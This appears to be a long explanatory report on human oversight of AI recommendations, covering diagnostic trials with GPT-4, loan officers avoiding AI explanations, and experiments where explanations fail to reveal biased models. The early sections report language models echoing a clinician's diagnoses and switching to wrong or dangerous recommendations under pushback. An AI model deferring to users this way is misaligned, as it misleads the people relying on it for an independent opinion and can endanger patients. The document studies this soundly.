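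The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised to compare its own analysis with the physician's. One group of 27 physicians could consult it from the start. The other 43 first completed the whole form using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and kept or revised those answers. The second group's procedure is pre-recommendation reasoning, though about diagnoses rather than moral questions.

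| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, and its results are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage to an 8-point disadvantage for physicians who judge first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9% better when they saw the AI's answer first, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that the researchers call exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

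The physicians who went first were willing to revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of the 43 never discussed a case with the AI beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed at least some of their answers. These revisions count against the worry that people who have stated their reasons will defend them no matter what. But they do not show that the physicians could tell good advice from bad, because the AI was usually right and a physician who copied it would also have improved.

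Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A person working with an AI should either do better than the AI alone or at least do no worse than the person alone. Everett's physicians met the second standard but not the first. In the heart-sound experiment, participants scored below the AI in the first block, and once it began to fail they scored above it but below people working unaided. Neither trial tested whether written reasons help people avoid following an AI that has started to fail, which is what a bank would most want to know.

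### When the AI repeats the physician

While running the trial, the facilitator noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often resembled the physician's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the trial, quotes the instruction meant to prevent this, which told the AI to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". But the physician's answers were already in the text the AI had received.

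The researchers then examined 58 cases, 29 from each group, to see whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had written before using the AI. When the AI had received the physician's diagnoses, its list included all three in 48% of cases. When the AI had answered first, the researchers compared its list with the diagnoses a physician in the other group had given for the same case, and all three appeared in 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

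This analysis was small and the researchers planned it only after seeing the transcripts, but a follow-up found the same pattern. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran cases from the trial through a related model, GPT-4o. Only 8% of GPT-4o's lists shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's list before it saw that list, compared with 79% afterward.

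They also tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published cases, giving the models prepared notes from an imaginary clinician. When the notes included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20 percentage points more often, though presumably some of that gain came from copying the notes. The models listed the correct diagnosis 5 points less often on average when the notes left it out. GPT-4o dropped by 30 points, while one configuration of the newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't drop at all.

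Repetition is a problem because physicians may take it for confirmation. The AI's agreement is informative only if it agrees more often when the physician is right than when she is wrong. Lopez and colleagues tested this by having the imaginary clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o's agreement proved almost worthless as evidence. It switched every time when it had the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, but it also switched 97% of the time when it had the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one.

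GPT-5 with reasoning enabled had the opposite weakness. It abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a correct argument only 26% to 28% of the time. Its agreement would be stronger evidence that a physician was right, but a physician who was right would often fail to change its answer.

The models also repeated dangerous next steps suggested in the misleading notes. Clinicians had rated the suggested steps by how much harm they could cause, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of the ones rated potentially fatal in at least one of its 20 attempts at each case. Keeping only the steps that a model recommended in more than half of its attempts cut the average share of potentially fatal steps across all the models from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

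No physicians took part in these simulations, so the results do not show how often a physician would act on a mistake the AI had repeated. The physicians in Everett's trial improved with the AI's help even though it often repeated their diagnoses. They might have improved more with an independent opinion, but the trial did not test this.

### Keeping the two opinions apart

Pre-recommendation reasoning therefore protects the independence of both opinions only if the physician commits to her assessment before seeing the AI's answer and the AI answers before seeing her reasons. The second condition is easy to miss because a physician who pastes her notes into a chatbot may think she is giving it useful context. Software could easily meet this condition by saving her assessment, sending the AI only the case, and revealing the two opinions together. Some of the physicians who broke the trial's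 instructions did part of this by accident when they pasted in the case without their answers.

Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, suggests that before buying a diagnostic tool, a hospital ask the seller for a demonstration in which a physician and the AI each record an impression of the same case before seeing the other's. The seller would then show what happens when the two disagree. Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, would want to know how a second opinion was formed before being reassured by it.

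For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend the simpler method of getting the AI's list of diagnoses before typing in one's own. This keeps the AI's opinion independent, but the list may influence the physician if she reads it before making up her mind. They also found that models copied less when the clinician's notes began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". Misleading notes had made the three models tested this way less likely to list the right diagnosis, and the statement reversed most or all of that effect. But it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions, and a physician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to include the statement.

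The loan officer's credit score cannot repeat his judgment if it depends only on the application. But suppose the bank adds a language model that reads the whole file, including the officer's notes, and writes a recommendation. The officer writes that the baker's employment gap suggests an unstable income, and the model lists unstable income as a reason to refuse. His manager sees two assessments that agree, but the model has only repeated the officer's, and the officer never asked about the gap. The bank's requirement to write reasons first has made his assessment look better supported than it is.

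### Skill and responsibility

In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which Bihorac describes, W. Michael Brode recommends that physicians form their own assessment before they consult AI. He also asks developers to build an opportunity to do this into their software, so that it does not depend on each physician's self-discipline. The two trials give little support to this advice as a way to improve diagnoses today. They also provide little evidence about whether physicians who always start from the AI's answer will still be able to diagnose without it in ten years. Despite their results, Schlicker and colleagues think that independent assessments may help preserve diagnostic skill, though making them takes some time.

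A preprint by Fan and colleagues (2026) offers some evidence on skill. According to Bihorac, they randomly assigned 496 fourth-year medical students in China to practise with different kinds of help. One AI gave answers on request, while another gave no answers but asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access to the tools, the students had to diagnose one difficult case on their own.

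| How students started practising | Correct diagnosis a week later |
|---|---|
| AI that only asked for their reasoning | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

Explaining their reasoning seems to have taught students more than having answers available. But students who worked through the hard cases alone did worst, so the benefit probably came from being questioned and not just from thinking unaided. An AI that asks about a drooping eyelid also hints that the eyelid matters. A loan officer who writes his reasons on a form and gets no response may be closer to the students who worked alone. The result comes from a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students, which could have distorted the result if those who dropped out differed between groups.

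There is also a moral argument for judging first. In *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) worry that doctors who always start from an AI's suggestion will become good at correcting drafts but get little practice at working out a diagnosis themselves. They describe a clinician's first thought as awkward, partial and sometimes wrong, but also as the point where responsibility begins. On this view, a physician who only corrects an AI's draft has less of a stake in the diagnosis than one who started with her own judgment, even if they reach the same answer.

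That claim is about felt responsibility, which neither trial measured. Schlicker and colleagues asked about confidence and trust, and Everett and colleagues asked whether physicians enjoyed working with the AI and would use it again. The heart-sound results could fit either possibility. A physician who classified a murmur correctly and then changed her answer might feel especially responsible for the mistake, because she had been right. Or she might feel that she had done her part, and that a system with a 96% record had overridden her judgment.

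## Loan officers who choose not to see the explanation

An explanation can affect a loan officer's decision only if he looks at it, and he may prefer not to. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, gave people this choice in an experiment with real loans. Most participants wanted to see the algorithm's prediction, but fewer than half wanted to see the explanation for it. Those whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to avoid the explanation, mainly when it might concern race and gender. In a second experiment, people offered less money for an explanation just after learning something that made it more useful.

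### Two borrowers and an optional explanation

Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, according to the plan he registered beforehand, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025). They acted as loan officers for a private American lender. Each compared two real, unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants knew that if Chan randomly selected their response, it would decide what happened to actual $10,000 loans. Half were to receive a fixed bonus and half a bonus that depended on repayment. The amounts were $0.50 and $1.00, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by Altiorem, a sustainable-finance library.

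Sources differ on the choice participants faced. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes them dividing a single loan between the two borrowers. That was Chan's early plan, with a choice between a 90/10 and a 50/50 split. The change history in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register experiments, shows that before the launch he replaced this with a choice between approving one loan and approving both. This is probably the version he ran, since the 2026 abstract also refers to approving loans. In this version, an override meant also lending to the high-risk borrower, which took nothing from the low-risk borrower but exposed the lender to more risk.

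Chan randomly varied what participants knew about the explanation before they chose whether to see it. Some got no hint about its contents, and some got a hint that the AI might use financial factors. Others got a hint that the AI might use demographics, which presented the explanation as a fairness audit. For another set of participants, he replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. He also planned two groups that had no choice, one that would always see an explanation and one that never would.

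The explanation had three versions. The first vaguely described how a neural network predicts risk. The second added the financial reasons for the high-risk label, and the third also added the effects of race and gender. Chan calculated these effects with SHAP, which measures an input's effect as the average change in the prediction when that input is added to different combinations of the others.

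About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction when they could, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation.

### How the bonus changed what people wanted to know

Participants whose pay depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the prediction and less likely to ask for the explanation. A general dislike of extra reading would have reduced requests for both. The size of the effect differs between versions of the paper, and Altiorem's figures appear to come from the later one.

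| Effect of repayment-linked pay | 2025 versions | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| More avoidance of explanations | About 10 percentage points, with the fairness hint | 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5% |
| The same effect with financial framing or hidden demographics | "Disappeared" | "Faded" |

The two estimates in the first row may not conflict. The 10-point estimate is for participants given the fairness hint, while the 8.8-point estimate could be an average across several hints, since Altiorem describes avoidance as strongest when the explanation was framed as an audit. Chan may also have revised his analysis. The 19.5% is a relative change, which implies a starting rate of about 45% (8.8 / 0.195). Altiorem presents the change as a rise in avoidance, which would be from 45% to 54%. But 45% is also the overall share who looked at the explanation, so the original comparison may have been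 a fall in looking from about 45% to 36%.

The change in the second row is more important. "Disappeared" comes from the November 2025 abstract, which the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reproduces, but Chan used the weaker word in 2026. The Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarising a December 2025 version, wrote that the gap "almost vanished" when participants could not see demographics. The safest conclusion is that pay made much less difference in these conditions, though it may still have made some.

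This pattern is good evidence of wilful ignorance. People paid on repayment seem to have skipped the explanation to avoid finding out whether the profitable choice was discriminatory. If they had skipped it only because the prediction was all they needed to earn their bonus, they should have skipped a financial explanation just as often.

The fixed-pay group also makes it possible to tell wilful ignorance from haste, because these participants had the same amount to read but no bonus to protect. Many of them skipped the explanation too, so the bonus accounts for only about 9 or 10 points of the avoidance. The other participants who skipped it may have expected jargon, had little interest in how the AI worked, or wanted to avoid an awkward decision even with no money at stake.

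The loan officer might also have a stronger motive to avoid the explanation than Chan's participants did, because he could lose a promotion over bad loans, while they stood to gain a bonus of a dollar. But he has professional duties that people on Prolific do not, and he may have to answer to someone for a discriminatory refusal.

### Moral wiggle room

Economists studied this kind of avoidance long before Chan applied the idea to AI. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), one person, the "dictator", chose between two options that paid money to himself and a stranger. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) gives the payoffs in dollars.

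| Option | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dictator 6, stranger 1 | Dictator 6, stranger 5 |
| B | Dictator 5, stranger 5 | Dictator 5, stranger 1 |

Option A always pays the dictator a dollar more than option B. If the dictator's and the stranger's interests conflict, A pays the stranger four dollars less. If their interests agree, A is better for both of them. In one group, the dictators knew that the interests conflicted, and 74% of them chose B.

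Another group knew only that the two situations were equally likely. They could click a button to find out, for free, which one they were in. Even so, 44% did not click, and 86% of those people chose A. Among those who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% chose A.

Some of the people who avoided the information would probably have chosen B if the experimenters had shown them the payoffs. About 38% of the dictators who had a button chose A without looking (44% × 86%), while only 26% chose A when they knew how much it would reduce the stranger's payoff. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. They call the uncertainty that lets people act selfishly without appearing so "moral wiggle room."

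A more charitable interpretation is that people sincerely think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know someone will otherwise suffer. Spiekermann, who proposed this with a colleague, still thinks people are obliged to find things out when doing so is easy and makes a better outcome more likely. The loan officer would be obliged to look if the explanation of the baker's score were one click away.

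The original result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that participants were only trying to impress the experimenter. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies of the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, remained ignorant. But the share ranged from 16% to 73%, and some experiments with Norwegian participants, donations or relationships of trust found no effect. Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable part of the ignorance. Time pressure makes it more common, so a loan officer with thirty files to review may be more likely to skip the explanation.

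Ignorance is only a useful excuse if other people accept it. Chan asked participants whether to reduce the bonus of someone who was paid based on loan repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. On average, they took away 13.3% of that person's earnings. Penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the score.

Participants seem to have regarded deliberate ignorance as an additional fault, though under Chan's plan they would pay only one cent for each dollar they took away as punishment. Other experiments suggest that ignorance can work as an excuse. Grossman and Hua cite one by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which it still gave people some protection from blame. A bank could weaken the excuse by logging which explanations its officers open, because officers could no longer pass off deliberate ignorance as an oversight.

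### What people did when they learned of the bias

When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to override the AI. Altiorem also gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies that overrides rose from about 18% to about 26%. So roughly three-quarters still accepted the recommendation after learning that the AI had penalised a borrower for being non-white or female.

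The result is still closer to a measure of moral attention than most in this field. Chan also paid participants to estimate how well the borrowers would do, and the effect stayed the same when he adjusted for these estimates. People therefore seem to have overridden the AI because they thought its recommendation was unfair, not because they thought it was inaccurate. The adjustment cannot completely rule out doubts about accuracy, since a single estimate may not capture all of them.

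It is unclear whether the 7.4 points predict the effect of a compulsory explanation, because Altiorem's summary doesn't make clear which of Chan's comparisons produced the figure. He planned to randomly assign some people to always see an explanation and others to never see one. Comparing those groups would directly estimate the effect of compulsory display, including on people who didn't read the explanation. But he also randomly assigned the version of the explanation among people who had chosen to see one. Comparing those versions would show that information about race and gender caused more overrides, but only among people willing to look.

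Suppose the 7.4% figure comes from people who chose to look. A bank with 100 officers then makes the explanation compulsory, and 55 of them would not otherwise have looked. If those 55 respond as the rest do, the bank would get about four extra overrides (55 × 7.4%) for each discriminatory recommendation it puts to all 100. If they do not care about discrimination, it would get none. But if they had avoided the explanation because they knew it would trouble them, they might respond more strongly than the officers who looked voluntarily.

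The wiggle-room experiments give some reason for optimism here. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons involving 6,531 people. It found that 40% of participants avoided information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it. If being able to avoid the information made no difference to those who looked anyway, the whole fall came from the 40% who did not look, and about 39% of them (15.6 ÷ 40) would have acted altruistically if they had known the consequences.

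However, the information in these games is much easier to interpret than a credit explanation. A dictator who sees the payoffs knows at once that option A will cost the stranger four dollars, but a loan officer who reads a list of factors would not learn from it why the baker had stopped working.

### Offering less for a more useful explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between money and fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and earned a bonus if they were right. An AI had labelled the borrower "high risk", and participants could bid for a one-line explanation of the main reason for the label. Chan used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which a person states the most they would pay and then buys at a randomly drawn price if that price is no higher than their bid. Because a bid does not affect the price, people do best by bidding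 what the explanation is worth to them.

After the first bid, participants learned from a private note that the borrower's two-year employment gap was due to an accredited training programme. The AI was trained on data in which gaps usually resulted from dismissal, so it might have misinterpreted this one. Participants then bid again.

The note makes the explanation more useful because neither is enough alone. Suppose a borrower labelled high-risk normally has a 70% chance of defaulting, and the employment gap is the main reason for half of these labels. Suppose also that the chance of default is only 30% when the gap is the main reason and was due to training. The table shows how often a participant's best possible prediction would be right.

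| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 70% | 70% |
| With the note | 50% | 70% |

Without the note, the participant should predict default whatever reason the explanation gives, so buying it would not improve the prediction. With the note but no explanation, the participant does not know whether the label is based on the gap. The chance of default is then 50%, halfway between 30% and 70%, so either prediction is right half the time. With both the note and the explanation, the participant can predict repayment if the reason is the gap and default if it is low income, and be right 70% of the time in either case. The explanation therefore improves accuracy by 20 percentage points once the participant has the note.

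Participants nevertheless bid 25.6% less after reading the note. They may have felt that they knew enough about the borrower, or seen the note as a replacement for the explanation. Chan attributes the fall to participants' failure to reason contingently, that is, to work out in advance what they would do under each possible answer. When participants first worked through two examples that demonstrated the logic, their bids rose by 23.7% instead.

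Everyone bid without the note before they bid with it, so some of the fall could reflect waning curiosity. *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), Chan's registration of this experiment, shows that the people who received the examples bid in the same order. Their bids rose, which waning curiosity does not easily explain. Participants may also have taken the examples as a hint that the experimenter expected higher bids, although they were bidding with real money.

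The baker's case works the same way. An officer who has spoken to her and knows she was on maternity leave may think he doesn't need the explanation, because he already understands the gap. But unless he sees that the gap lowered her score, he can't tell whether her leave is a reason to override the score. The officers who know their applicants best could therefore gain the most from explanations and still not bother to open them. Training with a few worked cases might help, and it would cost the bank little.

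### Should the bank make its officers look?

Altiorem's summary suggests that rules such as the EU's AI Act may reduce moral wiggle room. But Article 13 does not require an explanation of every score, so the bank could probably comply and still show the explanation only when a loan officer clicks a button.

Chan's results are a reason to remove the button. If people skip explanations partly because they suspect what they will find, the officers most tempted to discriminate for profit are the least likely to press the button. Advertising the explanation as a fairness check could make this worse. Linh Vu, who led the 2023 meta-analysis, warns that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and so encourages wilful ignorance, though she adds that researchers should test this more systematically. She suggests making the ethical option the default instead.

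The bank could show the explanation beside every score by default and let the officer close it, which is milder than forcing him to read it. Grossman and Hua describe a 2014 experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when people had to actively choose whether to see the information, and was lowest when they saw it unless they opted out. The officer could still avoid the explanation, but he would have to close it, which makes it harder to pretend that he just didn't get round to reading it.

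Displaying an explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone will think about it, just as the word "Verify" didn't make Skitka's students check their gauges reliably. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation based on whether they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. An officer who earns a bonus on repayment and already has the score may expect little benefit of any kind. Requiring the explanation to be displayed doesn't change this, and after a few hundred files he may stop noticing the list. Chan's experiment could not detect such fatigue because participants made only one lending decision.

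Incentives can increase attention, depending on what they reward. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had people solve difficult mazes with an AI's help for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. People overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was larger. That bonus rewarded them for catching the AI's mistakes, whereas Chan's rewarded people for lending to those who would repay, even if the AI had treated someone else unfairly. If a bank makes explanations compulsory but keeps paying its officers based on repayment, they would still have a reason to disregard the explanations.

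People can also find excuses after they know the facts. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes, but one was arbitrarily paid at a higher rate. The better-paid person then divided their joint earnings and kept 59% on average. When these people later divided money between two strangers in the same position, many still favoured the better-paid stranger, although they gained nothing from it. People who had not made the earlier, self-interested decision divided the money equally. Those who had made it seem to have persuaded themselves that the higher rate was deserved.

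The loan officer could similarly read that the score penalises women who have taken maternity leave and decide that his job is to protect the bank's money, whatever the reason for the risk. This could be why so many of Chan's participants accepted a recommendation they knew was biased, though some may have believed from the start that a lender should use any information that predicts repayment.

An explanation can even serve as an excuse for bias. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder. In it, 310 people, mostly Swiss students, read about a bank whose screening discriminated against applicants with foreign-sounding names. Participants were less outraged when an AI had discriminated than when an employee had, and even less outraged if they learned that the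 AI had picked up its bias from decades of unequal lending. They were outsiders with no decision to make, but a loan officer might also find a bias more acceptable once he understands where it came from.

A rule would therefore have to specify what the explanation contains. Otherwise, the bank could comply with a useless one, like Chan's vague description of a neural network. Even a detailed list of inputs may omit race and gender because the model uses other inputs as proxies for them. The layout matters too. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people understood a biased model better and noticed more bias when colours or printed numbers showed each input's importance explicitly. Those who understood the model better also trusted it less, which is the right response to a biased model. Some design choices changed how much bias people perceived without changing how well they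 understood the model.

The case for requiring loan officers to see the explanation is strongest if it is short, identifies the feature that matters and comes with a reason to use it. A field experiment suggests that this reason need not be financial. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Altiorem's summary also mentions giving auditors access to explanations. An auditor whose pay does not depend on repayment would have less reason to avoid them, but the baker would already have been refused unless the audit came before the decision.

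## Explanations that fail to expose a biased model

Making the loan officer look at an explanation helps only if he can recognise a fault in it. Researchers have tested this by pairing biased models with explanations that should have revealed the bias. In a medical experiment, a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations recovered little of the lost accuracy. In an experiment on loans, people noticed when a model used gender but not when it used attendance at a women's college, and in both cases the explanation led them to accept fewer women. In a third experiment, on biographies, explanations changed how often people overrode the model but did not help them override it in the right cases.

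### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues published the medical experiment in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians judged two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. *The Hospitalist* reports that 231 clinicians saw only the predictions, while 226 also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

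Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports how the models changed this.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | About −9 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a further loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, so the experiment does not prove that heatmaps are useless. But even a gain of 7 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

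One of the biased models tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap could highlight areas of low bone density, which is common at that age but is not a sign of pneumonia. Because a heatmap shows which area influenced a prediction but not why, a clinician had to work out that the model was responding to bone density, that this indicated the patient's age, and that the prediction was therefore unreliable. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

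Heatmaps may not add much even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmap-style explanations. The increase from adding the explanations was not significant.

Jabbour's team measured diagnostic accuracy, so their results do not show whether clinicians thought the model treated older patients unfairly.

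### Gender on the list, or a women's college

The loan officer's list of factors is easier to read than a heatmap. If the model uses gender, the list can include "gender." But the model may instead use a proxy feature, an input that stands in for a protected trait. Attendance at a women's college, for example, is a proxy for gender.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared these two cases. They took real loans from the American lending website Prosper and gave each applicant an invented gender or college, so that women appeared to have repaid late more often than men. Some of the models they trained on this data used gender and marked women down directly, while others used college and marked down graduates of women's colleges.

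The researchers analysed data from 350 people, recruited online, who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw five real facts about each applicant, such as occupation and loan amount, plus either gender or college. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants saw only these predictions. Others also saw a bar chart of how much each input had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". The researchers did not mention fairness before or during the first round.

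When the chart included gender, people noticed the problem. They rated the model's fairness to men and women 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale than people without a chart did, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model was 33 percentage points higher. When the chart included colleges, neither measure changed significantly. Giving unfairness as a reason is a fairly good sign of moral attention, although the questionnaire listed it as an option, which may have suggested it to some people.

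Noticing the unfairness did not lead people to correct it. Their acceptance rate for women was 13 percentage points lower with a chart that showed gender than with no chart, and 7 points lower with a chart that showed colleges. Acceptance of men did not change significantly in either case. So the explanations increased agreement with the model's biased predictions whether or not people recognised the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

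Participants' written comments support this. In each round, they had to justify four of their ten decisions after making them. Those who saw the chart took reasons from it, writing that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college" or that a mixed college was "listed as a good one", although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings.

These explanations would have seemed successful to an experimenter who recorded only accuracy, which rose by about 4 points when the chart showed gender and 2 points when it showed colleges. But the researchers had designed the outcomes used for scoring so that women paid late more often, and people who refused more women therefore tended to score better. The bank could make the same mistake if it judges its officers' decisions by past repayments and its own past treatment of women made it harder for them to repay.

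Explanations may also make people's decisions less fair even after they stop seeing the model's predictions. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin in which this happened.

### What disclosing the proxy changed

After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that the figure should be at least 80%, a threshold from American anti-discrimination rules. Some of the participants who saw colleges also learned which ones were associated with women. The rest got only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies.

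| Change | Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Women accepted (percentage points) | Women's acceptance rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the chart, with gender on it | −0.89 | −13 | −0.13 |
| Adding the chart, with colleges on it | Not significant | −7 | −0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias to people with a gender chart | Not significant | +8 | Not significant |
| Disclosing the bias to people with a college chart | −0.43 | +7 | +0.10 |
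| Disclosing the bias and the college link to people with a college chart | −0.66 | +10 | +0.16 |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link to people who saw colleges but no chart | −0.42 | Not significant | Not significant |

People who learned about the college link without seeing a chart considered the model less fair, but their decisions did not change significantly. They may not have known which predictions to reverse, because only the chart showed how much the college had counted in each. But a chart was not enough for people who did not know about the link. One participant who had received only the general warning thought that Bryn Mawr might be a women's college, but did not know how to spot discrimination from the charts.

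The disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the chart. People who had both did not treat men and women significantly more equally than people who had neither. If the bank already shows its officers a list of factors, it has a good reason to tell them about known biases too, but the experiment does not establish that doing both is better than showing only the score. Some participants kept trusting the model, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

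Everyone received some form of disclosure between the rounds, so the study had no comparison group to show how much decisions would have changed with practice alone. Participants may also have accepted more women because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

### How an innocent-looking list produces overtrust

Suppose the bank removes gender from its model but keeps the applicant's college. For years the bank gave women less time to repay than men, so women were late more often. If everyone had the same terms, 60 out of every 100 applicants would repay on time, whatever their gender or college.

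In the bank's records, graduates of women's colleges often repaid late, so the model learns to subtract points for those colleges. It recommends a loan if an applicant's total is above zero. Two applicants with the same income ask for the same amount.

| | Graduate of a women's college | Graduate of a mixed college |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | +2 | +2 |
| Small loan | +1 | +1 |
| College | −4 | +1 |
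| Total | −1 | +4 |
| Recommendation | Refuse | Grant |

The officer opens the first applicant's file and reads the numbers in the first column, which are an accurate account of how the model reached its recommendation about her. He checks them for signs of discrimination, finds no mention of gender, and assumes that she went to a weak college. He concludes that the model treats men and women alike. If he had 200 applications in front of him, he would see that it treats them differently.

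| | Applicants | Recommended for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 |
| Women from mixed colleges | 70 | 42 |
| Women from women's colleges | 30 | 3 |
| All women | 100 | 45 |

The officer believes that the model recommends loans for 60% of women, the same rate as for men, but the real figure is 45%, so he overtrusts the model by 15 percentage points. Of the 30 graduates of women's colleges, 18 would repay on time, but the model recommends loans for only three of the 30, so it wrongly rejects at least 15.

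If he had doubted the model, he might have investigated its refusals and reversed five of those 15. Because the list reassured him, he reverses only two, and three more women do not get loans.

The baker's employment gap would be even harder to recognise as a proxy, because a gap in earnings can be relevant to whether someone will repay. The officer would have to judge how much of the deduction reflected a real risk and how much arose because women are more likely to take parental leave.

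The loan experiment supports part of this account. People who saw colleges on the chart called the women's colleges bad and accepted fewer women. They also rated the model 0.69 points more predictable on a five-point scale, but not significantly fairer, than people without a chart did. Both groups had probably overtrusted the model from the start, since both lowered their ratings after learning about the bias and the college link. The chart failed to correct overtrust in the model's fairness, but there is no clear evidence that it created any.

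### The same predictions with different words highlighted

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, varied how biased an AI's explanations looked while keeping its predictions the same. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from the AI for each one. The AI was right about eight of the biographies. Its six mistakes all fitted gender stereotypes, as it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

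One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlighted words came from two real models, one trained on each vocabulary, so the explanations were accurate. The researchers chose biographies on which both models agreed, so the models made the same mistakes about the same people.

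Participants who saw job-related words rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 among those who saw gendered words. If a fair model is one that makes similar mistakes about men and women, both models were equally unfair, and the higher rating suggests overtrust. The higher rating could also be reasonable, because the questions were about the AI's procedures, and using "faculty" is arguably a fairer procedure than using "she". But a fairer procedure would not help a woman professor who missed a job advertisement because the model had labelled her a teacher.

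The researchers did not ask about fairness in the group without highlighting, so the experiment can't show whether job-related words raised people's trust or gendered words lowered it. Schoeffer and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which explanations that conveyed no information about an AI produced about as much trust as real ones.

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that highlighting gendered words instead of job-related ones also made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI. Across both groups, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%. Participants rated fairness after finishing the task, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their decisions.

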